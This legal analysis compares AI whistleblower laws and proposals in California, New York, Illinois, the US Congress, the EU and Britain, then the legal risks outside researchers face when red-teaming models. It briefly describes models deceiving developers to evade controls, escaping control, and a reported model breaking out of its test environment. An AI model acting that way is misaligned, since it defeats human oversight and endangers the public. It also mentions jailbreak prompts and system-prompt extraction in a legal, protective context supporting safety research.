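Third-party workers have an employer, or at least a client, but retaliation may come from a different company. The contractor in case B, who knows that a developer left bad test results out of its safety report, works for a testing firm. The developer has the stronger motive to retaliate, and it could drop the firm or ask it to keep the contractor off future projects. A law that protects the contractor only against the testing firm leaves the developer free to do either.

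### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a commentary by the legal research institute LawAI, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026. SB 53 does not require companies to publish how much computing power they use, so employees of other developers may not know whether it covers them.

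Before SB 53, California already had a general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. It protects employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law, either to a government agency or to someone at the company with the authority to deal with it. SB 53 expands what employees can report under this law by placing new legal duties on AI developers. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must follow the safety frameworks they publish, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. Section 1102.5 protects employees in any job who report violations of SB 53's rules.

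Only "covered employees" have protection when they report a danger that breaks no law. These are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The law lists four kinds of incident:

- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury (or, in the whistleblower provisions, to property damage);
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
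- the developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

It is unclear how many people this definition covers, so employees have to guess whether it includes them before they report. LawAI suggests that a court could read it as covering everyone who works on information security, since they all help prevent the theft of model weights, or only the few safety team members who handle catastrophic risks.

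The danger also has to be very large. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. LawAI points out that this definition has some odd results. A risk of killing 49 people is too small. A cyberattack that a human directs does not count, however much damage it does, and hundreds of deaths may not count if they occur in separate incidents. An employee also has to estimate the harm in advance, which is hard with a new technology.

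Under the law, covered employees may report a danger arising from a catastrophic risk, which exists before anyone is hurt. Any employee may also report a misleading safety statement without waiting for an accident. The list of incidents determines which employees are covered and what companies have to report. San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet that investigated the law, concluded that it mostly protects employees only after harm has occurred, but the text does not support this.

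SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect reports to a newspaper. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report every month, and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter.

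LawAI points out that a covered employee may use this channel if they act in good faith, but is protected against retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. Someone who sends an honest but poorly supported warning may therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies them and retaliates. If only a few people can use the channel, identifying who sent a report will not be difficult, and the law does not explicitly forbid a company to try.

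The rules for lawsuits are more favourable to the employee, who only has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A court can order the developer to stop the punishment while the case continues, and can make it pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

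The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. That is 0.002 per cent of $500 million, the threshold for a large developer, so it would barely affect even the smallest company in that category. The same company could pay up to $1 million for misleading the public about its safety framework. LawAI expects damages from a lawsuit to deter retaliation better than the fine.

The contractor in case B has evidence of a possible SB 53 violation. The law requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, so leaving out bad results may be a violation, unless the tests concerned lesser risks or the developer acted reasonably and in good faith. One of the developer's own employees could report the omission with legal protection, but the contractor cannot rely on SB 53 because the developer is not their employer. If the testing firm employs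 the contractor in California, the state's general whistleblower law probably bars the firm from punishing them, but the developer can still stop using the firm. A self-employed contractor has less protection, although LawAI thinks that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are an employee. Any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to California, but SB 53 does not protect them for doing so.

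### How SB 53 lost its contractors

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, as did an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the legislature passed SB 53, amendments reduced this group to covered employees. San Francisco Public Press tried to find out who had asked for the change, but Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. Letters in the state's files show that opponents had objected strongly to the original provisions, but they do not show who wrote the new ones.

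The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers from technology companies, and Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, supported early drafts of the law but were disappointed by the final version. They have a strong case, because contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to Public Press, and federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect contractors.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He said that if too many people were protected, more of them would use the protection unfairly, and that companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. But a contractor who told the Attorney General about missing test results would not be publishing anything. SB 53 protects reports only to authorities and people inside the company, and it exempts covered employees' reports from California's public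 records law.

LawAI criticizes the narrow scope overall but offers a better argument for it. The people responsible for handling serious risks are likely to be the ones who understand them, so their reports should be better informed. This matters most for dangers that involve no lawbreaking, because the Attorney General has no legal rule to judge such a report against and may have no AI experts to assess it. But the argument does not justify excluding external evaluators. The contractor in case B helped test the model and may know more about its dangerous abilities than most of the developer's staff. If legislators wanted informed reports, they could have defined the protected group by knowledge of the risks rather than by employer.

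### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792 in the U.S. Senate, H.R. 3460 in the House of Representatives) would cover almost any business that develops or uses AI. It could protect an employee of a hospital with a dangerous diagnostic system as well as an engineer at OpenAI. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the Senate bill on 15 May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties.

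The U.S. Senate text protects reports of anything the whistleblower reasonably believes to be an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation." A vulnerability is a security failure that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means, and the whistleblower does not have to show that it breaks any law. A violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

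Sayidali and colleagues apply the bill to the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face. They imagine an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told a government body. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected this employee. Under the bill, the employee could argue that the model posed a substantial and specific danger, but probably could not call the escape an AI security vulnerability, because the definition concerns people acquiring the technology, not the technology getting out by itself.

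The standard of "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe, which makes the standard much easier to meet than SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people. But the words "failure to appropriately respond" are new to federal whistleblower law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, want Congress to delete them. They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. They may exaggerate the burden, since the whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But the meaning of an appropriate response will be unclear until courts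 have decided some cases, and the first whistleblowers would bear that risk.

A second gap is that, apart from dangers and security failures, the bill covers only violations of federal law, while most rules written for AI developers are state laws. An employee who reported that a developer had ignored its safety framework, in breach of SB 53, would have no federal protection unless the violation also created a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the bill to cover violations of state laws that concern AI.

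Under the bill, a whistleblower could go to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or a supervisor or colleague with the power to act. If the employer retaliated, the whistleblower would complain to the Department of Labor and could take the case to a federal court and a jury if the department made no final decision within 180 days. A whistleblower who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the whistleblower into private arbitration first. The bill imposes no fine on the employer and offers the whistleblower no reward.

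### Contractors and evaluators under the federal bill

The bill covers independent contractors as well as employees, including former ones, but the U.S. Senate text defines an employer as someone who pays the covered individual for work. In case B, the developer pays the testing firm and the testing firm pays the contractor, so the contractor could sue the testing firm for retaliation but not the developer. A freelance tester whom the developer hired directly could sue the developer.

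The content of the report might also be a problem for the contractor. Leaving out test results may break California law, but that is not a federal violation. The contractor would have to argue that the results showed a substantial and specific danger that the developer had failed to deal with, but may not know enough about what the developer did afterwards to make that case.

Gitau and colleagues add that evaluators often test models unpaid under a partnership agreement, so the developer is not their employer under the bill. They would extend protection to anyone a company has given access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. They would also widen the definition of "employer" to include any organisation that can influence the person's work for the developer under a written contract. These changes would solve the contractor's main problem.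 They might also help an academic with early access to a model, but not the researcher in case A, who used an ordinary account.

Congress has protected contractors' staff before. A 2013 defence law protects employees of federal contractors who report wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron accounting scandal, protects people who report fraud against shareholders. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Department of Labor at first read the act so narrowly that it dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress amended the act in 2010, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court held that the act also covers employees of a public company's contractors.

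The concern in *Lawson* is less like that of the AI evaluators than Gitau and colleagues suggest when they call the two directly analogous. The plaintiffs in *Lawson* worked for private firms that managed mutual funds. The court let them sue their own employers, which the AI bill would already allow. It did not decide that an employee can sue the employer's client. The proposal to make developers answerable to people they do not employ would go further, and Congress would have to state it clearly in the bill instead of relying on courts to infer it.

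### The bill's progress in Congress

The bill went to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They say the amendment extended protection to contractors, but the original bill already names independent contractors.

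The defence bill then stalled. On 14 July a motion to begin debating it in the Senate failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported in November that the Senate had still not taken up the bill. Democrats had objected to military action involving Iran and to the overall level of spending, so the delay was unrelated to whistleblowers.

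In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate but fails if a single senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November (The Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Three of the bill's six original sponsors are Democrats, so the change of majority need not harm it.

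Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have divided the Great American AI Act, a large draft that had its own whistleblower protections, into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the plan would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If Congress adopted it, the final wording would determine whether SB 53's employee protections survived.

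### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its supporters chose to rely on the state's existing whistleblower law, according to San Francisco Public Press. This was probably better for employees than copying SB 53. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects people who report a violation of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whatever their job. It also covers former employees and individual contractors who do work for the business. Whistleblowers generally have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, unless there is an imminent danger or another good reason not to.

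Section 740 would help a freelance tester who worked directly for a developer. It would do much less for the contractor in case B, because it covers reports about the practices of one's employer. That contractor works for a testing firm that has done nothing wrong, and the developer is the firm's client.

Illinois also has a general Whistleblower Act. Since January 2025, it has protected employees who believe in good faith that their employer's conduct, even if legal, poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Like Section 740, it concerns the employer's own conduct, so it has the same weakness in case B.

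### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's 2019 directive protects people who learn of wrongdoing through their work. Besides employees, it covers self-employed people, shareholders, managers, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and anyone who works under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors or suppliers. It also protects people who help a whistleblower, colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work, and companies that the whistleblower owns or works for. LawAI considers protecting relatives particularly relevant to AI because couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in the industry. SB 53 would not stop a developer from dismissing a whistleblower's spouse.

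Since 2 August 2026 the directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Before then, someone who reported an AI developer had to connect the report to another area of law the directive covered, such as product safety or data protection. The directive still does not cover dangers that involve no breach of a rule. This gap matters less than it would in the United States, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a developer that ignores such a risk may be breaking the law.

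Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They can report inside the company or go straight to an authority, including the European Commission's AI Office, which has its own reporting tool. They can also go public if earlier reports have produced no suitable action, the public is in imminent danger, or an authority is unlikely to deal with the matter properly. Authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally respond to its substance within three months.

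If a whistleblower suffers harm after reporting, a court must presume that it was retaliation unless the company proves otherwise. This is more generous than the American rule, under which the worker must first show that the report contributed to the punishment. But each member state sets its own penalties and procedures, so the practical value of these rights varies by country.

The directive is the best of these laws for the contractor in case B. It covers people who work for contractors, and its list of forbidden retaliation includes cancelling a contract for goods or services. It also protects the whistleblower's firm, so a developer that dropped the firm in revenge would break the law. But the contractor would need reasonable grounds to believe the developer had breached the AI Act. If the developer left the results out of a public report but gave them to the AI Office, there may have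 been no breach. A contractor in California who reported an American developer to the AI Office might also struggle to find a European court that would hear a retaliation claim.

The directive mostly excludes outsiders, such as ordinary users or neighbours who watch a data centre going up, because they do not learn about the model through work. The researcher in case A could argue that they are covered if testing models is part of a university job, since the nature of the work does not matter. But the directive also requires that the person could suffer retaliation in that working context, and closing a private account may not qualify.

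### Britain's consultation

British law already protects workers who reasonably believe that they are reporting wrongdoing and that the report is in the public interest. The law covers crimes, breaches of legal obligations, dangers to someone's health or safety, and certain other kinds of wrongdoing. "Worker" includes agency staff and some contractors, but not people who are genuinely in business for themselves. Workers can report to their employer, to designated regulators and, under stricter conditions, to the press. An employment tribunal can award compensation without an upper limit.

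A consultation on reforming this law, open until 8 January 2027, covers whether to add AI risks as a new category. Many AI risks already fit the existing category of danger to health or safety, but a worker has to believe that the harm has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. Tribunals have understood "likely" to mean more probable than not. An engineer who believes that a model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster would struggle to meet this test, although most people would want to hear from that engineer. A new category would add little unless Parliament dropped the word "likely" and included dangers that are serious but improbable.

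Under the consultation's provisional view, volunteers may not qualify for protection. This could exclude unpaid model testers, whom the EU directive may cover. If the contractor in case B counts as the testing firm's worker, they would probably have a claim against the firm, but the developer would again be free to end the firm's contract.

### The AIWI–CARMA guide

Two American-focused groups have tried to set out what an AI whistleblower law should contain: the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. Their July guide, *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), draws on standards from a US government whistleblower office and the campaign group Transparency International.

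The same people wrote much of the criticism of the existing laws, so the critics' agreement is less impressive than it first appears. Ganz and Koch also co-wrote Sayidali's article and the analysis of the federal bill, and Koch co-wrote the LawAI commentary. Their legal points are specific enough to check against the statutes, and most are correct, but their statistics need more care. The guide credits whistleblower protections with exposing 40 per cent of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5 per cent for internal audits. The 40 per cent figure appears to be the share that fraud examiners attribute to all tips, including those from customers and suppliers whom no such law protected.

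The guide would protect contractors, consultants, board members and job applicants, as well as companies that assess or manage critical risks and those companies' employees. It would also protect people who help a whistleblower and people whom a company wrongly suspects of being one. The contractor in case B would clearly qualify. Ganz and Koch would also protect people who assist an official investigation, so an evaluator who answered the Attorney General's questions would be protected even if they hadn't volunteered the information.

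Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to include equity explicitly in back pay. Courts may already award lost equity, but Gitau and colleagues describe the case law on unvested shares as thin and contested. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. If such an engineer lost a year's work, double back pay would be between about $480,000 and $620,000 if a court counted only cash, and about $1.1 million if it also counted equity. Including equity would matter to people in Daniel Kokotajlo's position, but not to most external evaluators, who hold no shares in the developer.

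SB 53 says that a fall in the value of equity does not count as property damage, so a collapsing share price cannot by itself turn an incident into a billion-dollar catastrophe. San Francisco Public Press misread this clause to mean that a whistleblower could not recover losses if the company's share price fell.

Many AI researchers in the United States hold visas that depend on their employer, so dismissal can mean losing the right to stay as well as the job. By the time a court orders compensation two years later, the worker may have left the country. The guide proposes giving such workers temporary permission to remain. Gitau and colleagues suggest up to two years, renewable while a complaint is pending, and would treat the withdrawal of a visa petition as retaliation. The proposal requires documentary evidence of both the report and what the employer did next, which should make it harder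 for a dishonest worker to file a complaint just to gain time.

Another recommendation is to protect reports that people make as part of their job. Companies pay safety researchers to report dangers, so an employer might argue that a researcher who reported one was only doing their work and had not blown the whistle. Not every American state rejects this argument. Jubb's definition of whistleblowing would support the employer, but writing the argument into law would be absurd, because people who look for dangers would have less protection than colleagues who came across one by chance.

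The guide recommends the two-step burden of proof that SB 53 already uses. Following another California law, SB 497, it adds a presumption, which the employer could rebut, that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation. This would help workers dismissed soon after reporting, but an employer could wait until the 91st day, and the worker would then have to prove that the report contributed to the punishment.

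Ganz and Koch want fines to be a proportion of revenue. The analysis of the federal bill suggests fines of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue per violation. For a company with revenue of $500 million, that would be up to $5 million, 500 times California's maximum. The analysis also proposes prison sentences for managers who knowingly retaliate.

The guide does not recommend protecting public disclosure, on the grounds that this would be unprecedented in the United States. Gitau and colleagues, in an analysis published the same month and partly by the same people, also call it unprecedented but recommend it where other channels have failed or would be futile, or where danger is imminent. There is some precedent in the law that protects federal employees, under which the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 in favour of Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to cut security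 on flights. Private employees have no equivalent general right.

### Where the three groups stand

The table shows the law as of December 2026. "Third-party workers" includes people who contract directly with a developer and people who work for another firm, though the two groups often have different rights.

| Law or proposal | Status | Insiders | Third-party workers | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
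| SB 53 and California's general law | In force | All employees for violations; covered employees for catastrophic risks too | No protection against the developer; a testing firm's employees have some against the firm | None |
| New York's general law | In force | Violations and substantial, specific dangers | Individuals who contract directly with the developer | None |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in early November | Current and former employees | Protection only against whoever pays them | None |
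| EU Whistleblower Directive | Applies to AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Protected | Protected, including contractors' and suppliers' staff | Only if they learned of the breach through work |
| British law | In force; consultation open until 8 January 2027 | Protected as workers | Some, mainly against their own employer | None |
| AIWI–CARMA guide | Recommendation | Protected | Protected, including evaluators and their staff | Only as helpers or relatives of a whistleblower |

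The last column is nearly empty because these laws and proposals all start from the workplace. Whistleblower law can also protect people who are not workers. California's health care law, which San Francisco Public Press compares with SB 53, protects patients as well as staff when they report unsafe care. A hospital could retaliate against a patient by treating them worse or turning them away, so the law forbids this. A developer has similar power over a researcher who depends on its model, and a legislature could restrict that power without treating the researcher as an employee.

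## Legal risks for people who are not employees

A developer that objects to a researcher's tests can close the researcher's account the same day, without going to court. It can also sue or ask a prosecutor to bring charges. Congress wrote most of the relevant US laws before large AI models existed, so it is unclear how courts will apply them to someone who tricks a chatbot. This uncertainty alone deters people, because even a researcher who would win in court has to pay a lawyer first.

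### Closed accounts

Anyone who opens an account with a developer accepts its terms of service, a contract that includes a usage policy listing what users may not do with the model. A researcher testing whether a model will help cultivate a pathogen has to ask it for that help, which the policy forbids. The developer may then close the account or sue for breach of contract. A lawsuit is less likely, because contract law mainly compensates for financial loss and a few hundred test questions cause hardly any.

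*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended the accounts of researchers doing what they considered public-interest work. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the people involved, so readers cannot judge how many of the suspensions were fair. In one public case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, without warning or explanation after he showed that its image generator would reproduce copyrighted material. Replacing suspended accounts can cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

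Losing an account can end a person's other work on the same model. According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers therefore choose tamer subjects or share their results only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues, which leaves out everyone who was too worried to start. It shows that researchers fear losing their accounts, but not how much research this fear has prevented.

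Researchers who test several models must also follow several sets of rules. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) points out that Anthropic's terms could hinder studies of how models detect emotions, and that the company's ban on deceptive techniques leaves psychologists unsure whether they may run experiments involving deception.

People whose accounts are closed have little legal defence. The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard contract terms that forbid or penalise honest reviews, but it doesn't give anyone the right to test a product in ways the terms forbid. The practical remedy is to appeal to the developer. In early 2024 Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process at only three of the seven developers they examined. By October 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had one, according to Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, but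 none had published a standard deadline for decisions.

The same article describes a security researcher known as log4j, whose ChatGPT account OpenAI disabled for "Cyber Abuse". The researcher had recently posted about taking control of a Samsung television to see what data it collected, and denied using OpenAI's services to find or exploit flaws. By 28 October OpenAI had not confirmed what triggered the ban, and it is hard to write a good appeal without knowing that.

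Governments can cut off access too. In June 2026, the Trump administration effectively barred people who were not US nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*. Appealing to the developer would not restore access in such a case.

### Computer-misuse law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. A company can also sue if it has suffered certain kinds of harm, most often losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating an intrusion counts towards that sum.

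The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had looked up a licence plate in a database for money. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use that part of the computer, whatever his motive. By the same reasoning, a customer who asks a model a forbidden question has not exceeded their authorised access. But the court did not decide whether written terms, as well as technical barriers, can put part of a computer off limits.

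The legal risk is greater after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company acted without authorisation when it kept using Facebook after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. A researcher who opens a new account after a developer has expressly banned them may also be acting without authorisation.

In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the act. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results primarily to promote security or safety. The department also said that breaking a public website's terms of service was not enough for a federal charge. In 2026 CyberScoop reported that the technology industry was still trying to build on the policy.

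The policy binds only federal prosecutors, and the department can revise it. A developer can still sue, and a state prosecutor can still bring charges under state law. The policy also covers only security research. Finding prompts that bypass a model's safeguards probably qualifies, but testing whether a model encourages delusions or discriminates against job applicants may not.

Developers may describe testing as hacking even when they do not sue over it. In 2024 OpenAI accused the New York Times of hacking after the newspaper tested ChatGPT to gather evidence for its copyright lawsuit. OpenAI was defending itself against a large claim, but a researcher without the newspaper's lawyers might well take the accusation as a warning.

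### Copyright law and the 2024 decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumvention, which means getting past a technological measure, such as encryption, that keeps people out of a copyrighted work (Federal Register, 2024). Software is a copyrighted work, so the rule can apply to people who study it. Anyone injured by the circumvention can sue. Prosecutors can bring charges only if the person acted wilfully and for profit. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office.

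Security researchers already had an exemption from section 1201 of the DMCA. In the rulemaking round that ended in October 2024, AI researchers asked for one to study biased, sexually explicit and other harmful outputs. The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress refused it. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Perlmutter thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201, so an exemption would not have solved them. An official quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) said Congress or other agencies might want to act.

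Supporters of the exemption had tried to preempt this argument in a letter that August. The group, which included the industry-backed Hacking Policy Council, agreed that terms of service are not a technological measure but said that researchers faced several other barriers (HPC and Joint Academic Researchers, 2024). The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, which advises on exemptions, also took a different view from Perlmutter's, complaining in its own letter that software vendors used access controls to resist research that might expose flaws (NTIA, 2024).

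The refusal was only a partial defeat. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the Office did not consider three common methods to be circumvention: using prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a ban, and getting round limits on how quickly a user can send questions. Harley Geiger, one of the post's two writers, represented the Hacking Policy Council in the proceedings, so he had some reason to present the result as a win. Still, researchers can now cite the Office's view if a developer threatens them under section 1201 for using any of these methods.

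However, that view covers only copyright law, and courts do not have to accept it. Opening a second account may be safe under section 1201 but risky under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably remains unlawful.

Petitions for new exemptions in the next round were due by 24 August 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office published its proposals on 28 October (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Exemptions from this round will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Researchers who missed the deadline will have to wait for the following round.

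### Trade secrets and confidentiality

A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The owner can sue anyone who obtains it by improper means or discloses it in breach of a duty, and stealing it can be a crime. US law allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully. A user who reports what a chatbot said is therefore fairly safe, but one who extracts the developer's hidden instructions is less safe. In 2025 the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a competitor for allegedly extracting its hidden instructions with cleverly worded prompts, bringing trade-secret, computer-misuse and contract claims.

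The most useful American defence is section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code, which Congress added in 2016. It gives individuals immunity from federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers documents filed under seal in a lawsuit. Unlike most whistleblower law, it does not depend on employment, so users, suppliers and neighbours can rely on it.

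The immunity does not cover reports to journalists, foreign regulators or the developer's competitors. It also does not cover someone who reports a danger without suspecting a violation of law, so it excludes reports of many AI risks. The section does not excuse someone who broke into a computer to get the information. A company might also avoid the immunity by suing for breach of a confidentiality agreement instead of theft of a trade secret, since the text refers only to trade-secret law.

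People who report risks may also have to prove that they qualify for the immunity. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal court refused to dismiss the case at the outset because it did not yet know what was in the documents or how he planned to use them. Someone who eventually wins because of the immunity may therefore still have to pay for a legal defense.

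American courts sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement that would conceal a crime or a public danger, but nobody can count on this. European law offers more protection. The EU's 2016 trade-secrets directive protects people who reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest, whether or not they are workers. In England, where a duty of confidence can arise without a written agreement, a court can also decide that the public interest justified the disclosure.

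### Defamation and suits meant to silence critics

A company can sue for defamation over a false statement of fact that damages its reputation. In the United States, a well-known developer would probably have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. English law is harder on critics. The company must first show serious financial loss, but the critic then has to prove that the statement was true or establish another defence. English law protects peer-reviewed articles in scientific journals unless the writer acted with malice.

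Researchers can reduce the risk by reporting only what they observed. With saved transcripts, they can easily defend a statement like "The model gave instructions in 94 of 100 attempts", but outsiders rarely have evidence for "The company lied about its safeguards", because it is a claim about what people knew.

Some companies sue critics without much hope of winning, because the cost of a defence may silence them. Lawyers call these strategic lawsuits against public participation, or SLAPPs, and most US states have laws against them. Under California's law, a defendant can ask the court to strike out a claim early by showing that it arises from speech on a public issue. The company must then show that it will probably win. If it can't, the court strikes out the claim and the company pays the defendant's legal fees.

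A 2024 case suggests how such a law might protect AI researchers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had collected posts from the social network X and published reports on hate speech there. X sued, saying the group had broken its terms of service and cost it tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit and found that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X had avoided a defamation claim and sued over how the group gathered its data, which is also the most obvious ground for suing someone who tests a chatbot.

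Other courts do not have to follow that decision, and California's procedure does not apply to federal claims such as computer misuse. Congress has passed no equivalent law, and federal courts disagree about whether to apply the state laws. The EU adopted a directive against SLAPPs in 2024, but it covers only cases with a cross-border element. None of these laws stops a developer from closing an account.

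### Lost contracts and visa trouble

Businesses are mostly free to choose whom they work with, so a developer can stop hiring a testing firm or refuse a researcher early access to a model. The firm can sue if the developer broke an agreement but usually has no right to a new one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that auditors may expect future work or continued access to depend on favourable findings, even when their current fee does not.

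Retaliation of this kind is hard to prove. Longpre and colleagues report that some developers' research programmes never answered applicants and that knowing an employee seemed to help. When a critic's application gets no reply, the reason may be retaliation or a backlog.

A developer cannot cancel the visa of a researcher it does not employ, but it can complain to the researcher's university or company, which may sponsor the visa. Governments can act directly. In December 2025 the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, who was living in the United States as a permanent resident. A federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him. The dispute was about social media, but the government could use the same power against a foreign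 critic of an AI developer. Foreigners inside the United States can at least argue that the government is punishing their speech, while people refused a visa from abroad can seldom get a court to review the decision.

### The safe-harbour proposal of 2024

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers voluntarily give up some of these powers by offering two safe harbours, which are promises not to punish research done under stated conditions. A legal safe harbour would prevent lawsuits, and a technical one would prevent account closures.

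Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue anyone who did good-faith research and followed its disclosure rules. It would treat their testing as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claims under section 1201 and waive any terms of service that forbade the work. If somebody else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was in good faith.

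Under the technical safe harbour, the developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It could not refuse research on the grounds that the results might embarrass it. It would offer independent review of research proposals and a transparent appeals process, and would restore any account it had wrongly suspended.

Protection would depend mainly on what researchers did, not on who they were. They would have to:

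- test only the systems that the developer had opened to testing;
- report flaws promptly and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days;
- avoid disrupting services, destroying data or harming other users;
- stop if they came across other people's private data, report it and delete their copies.

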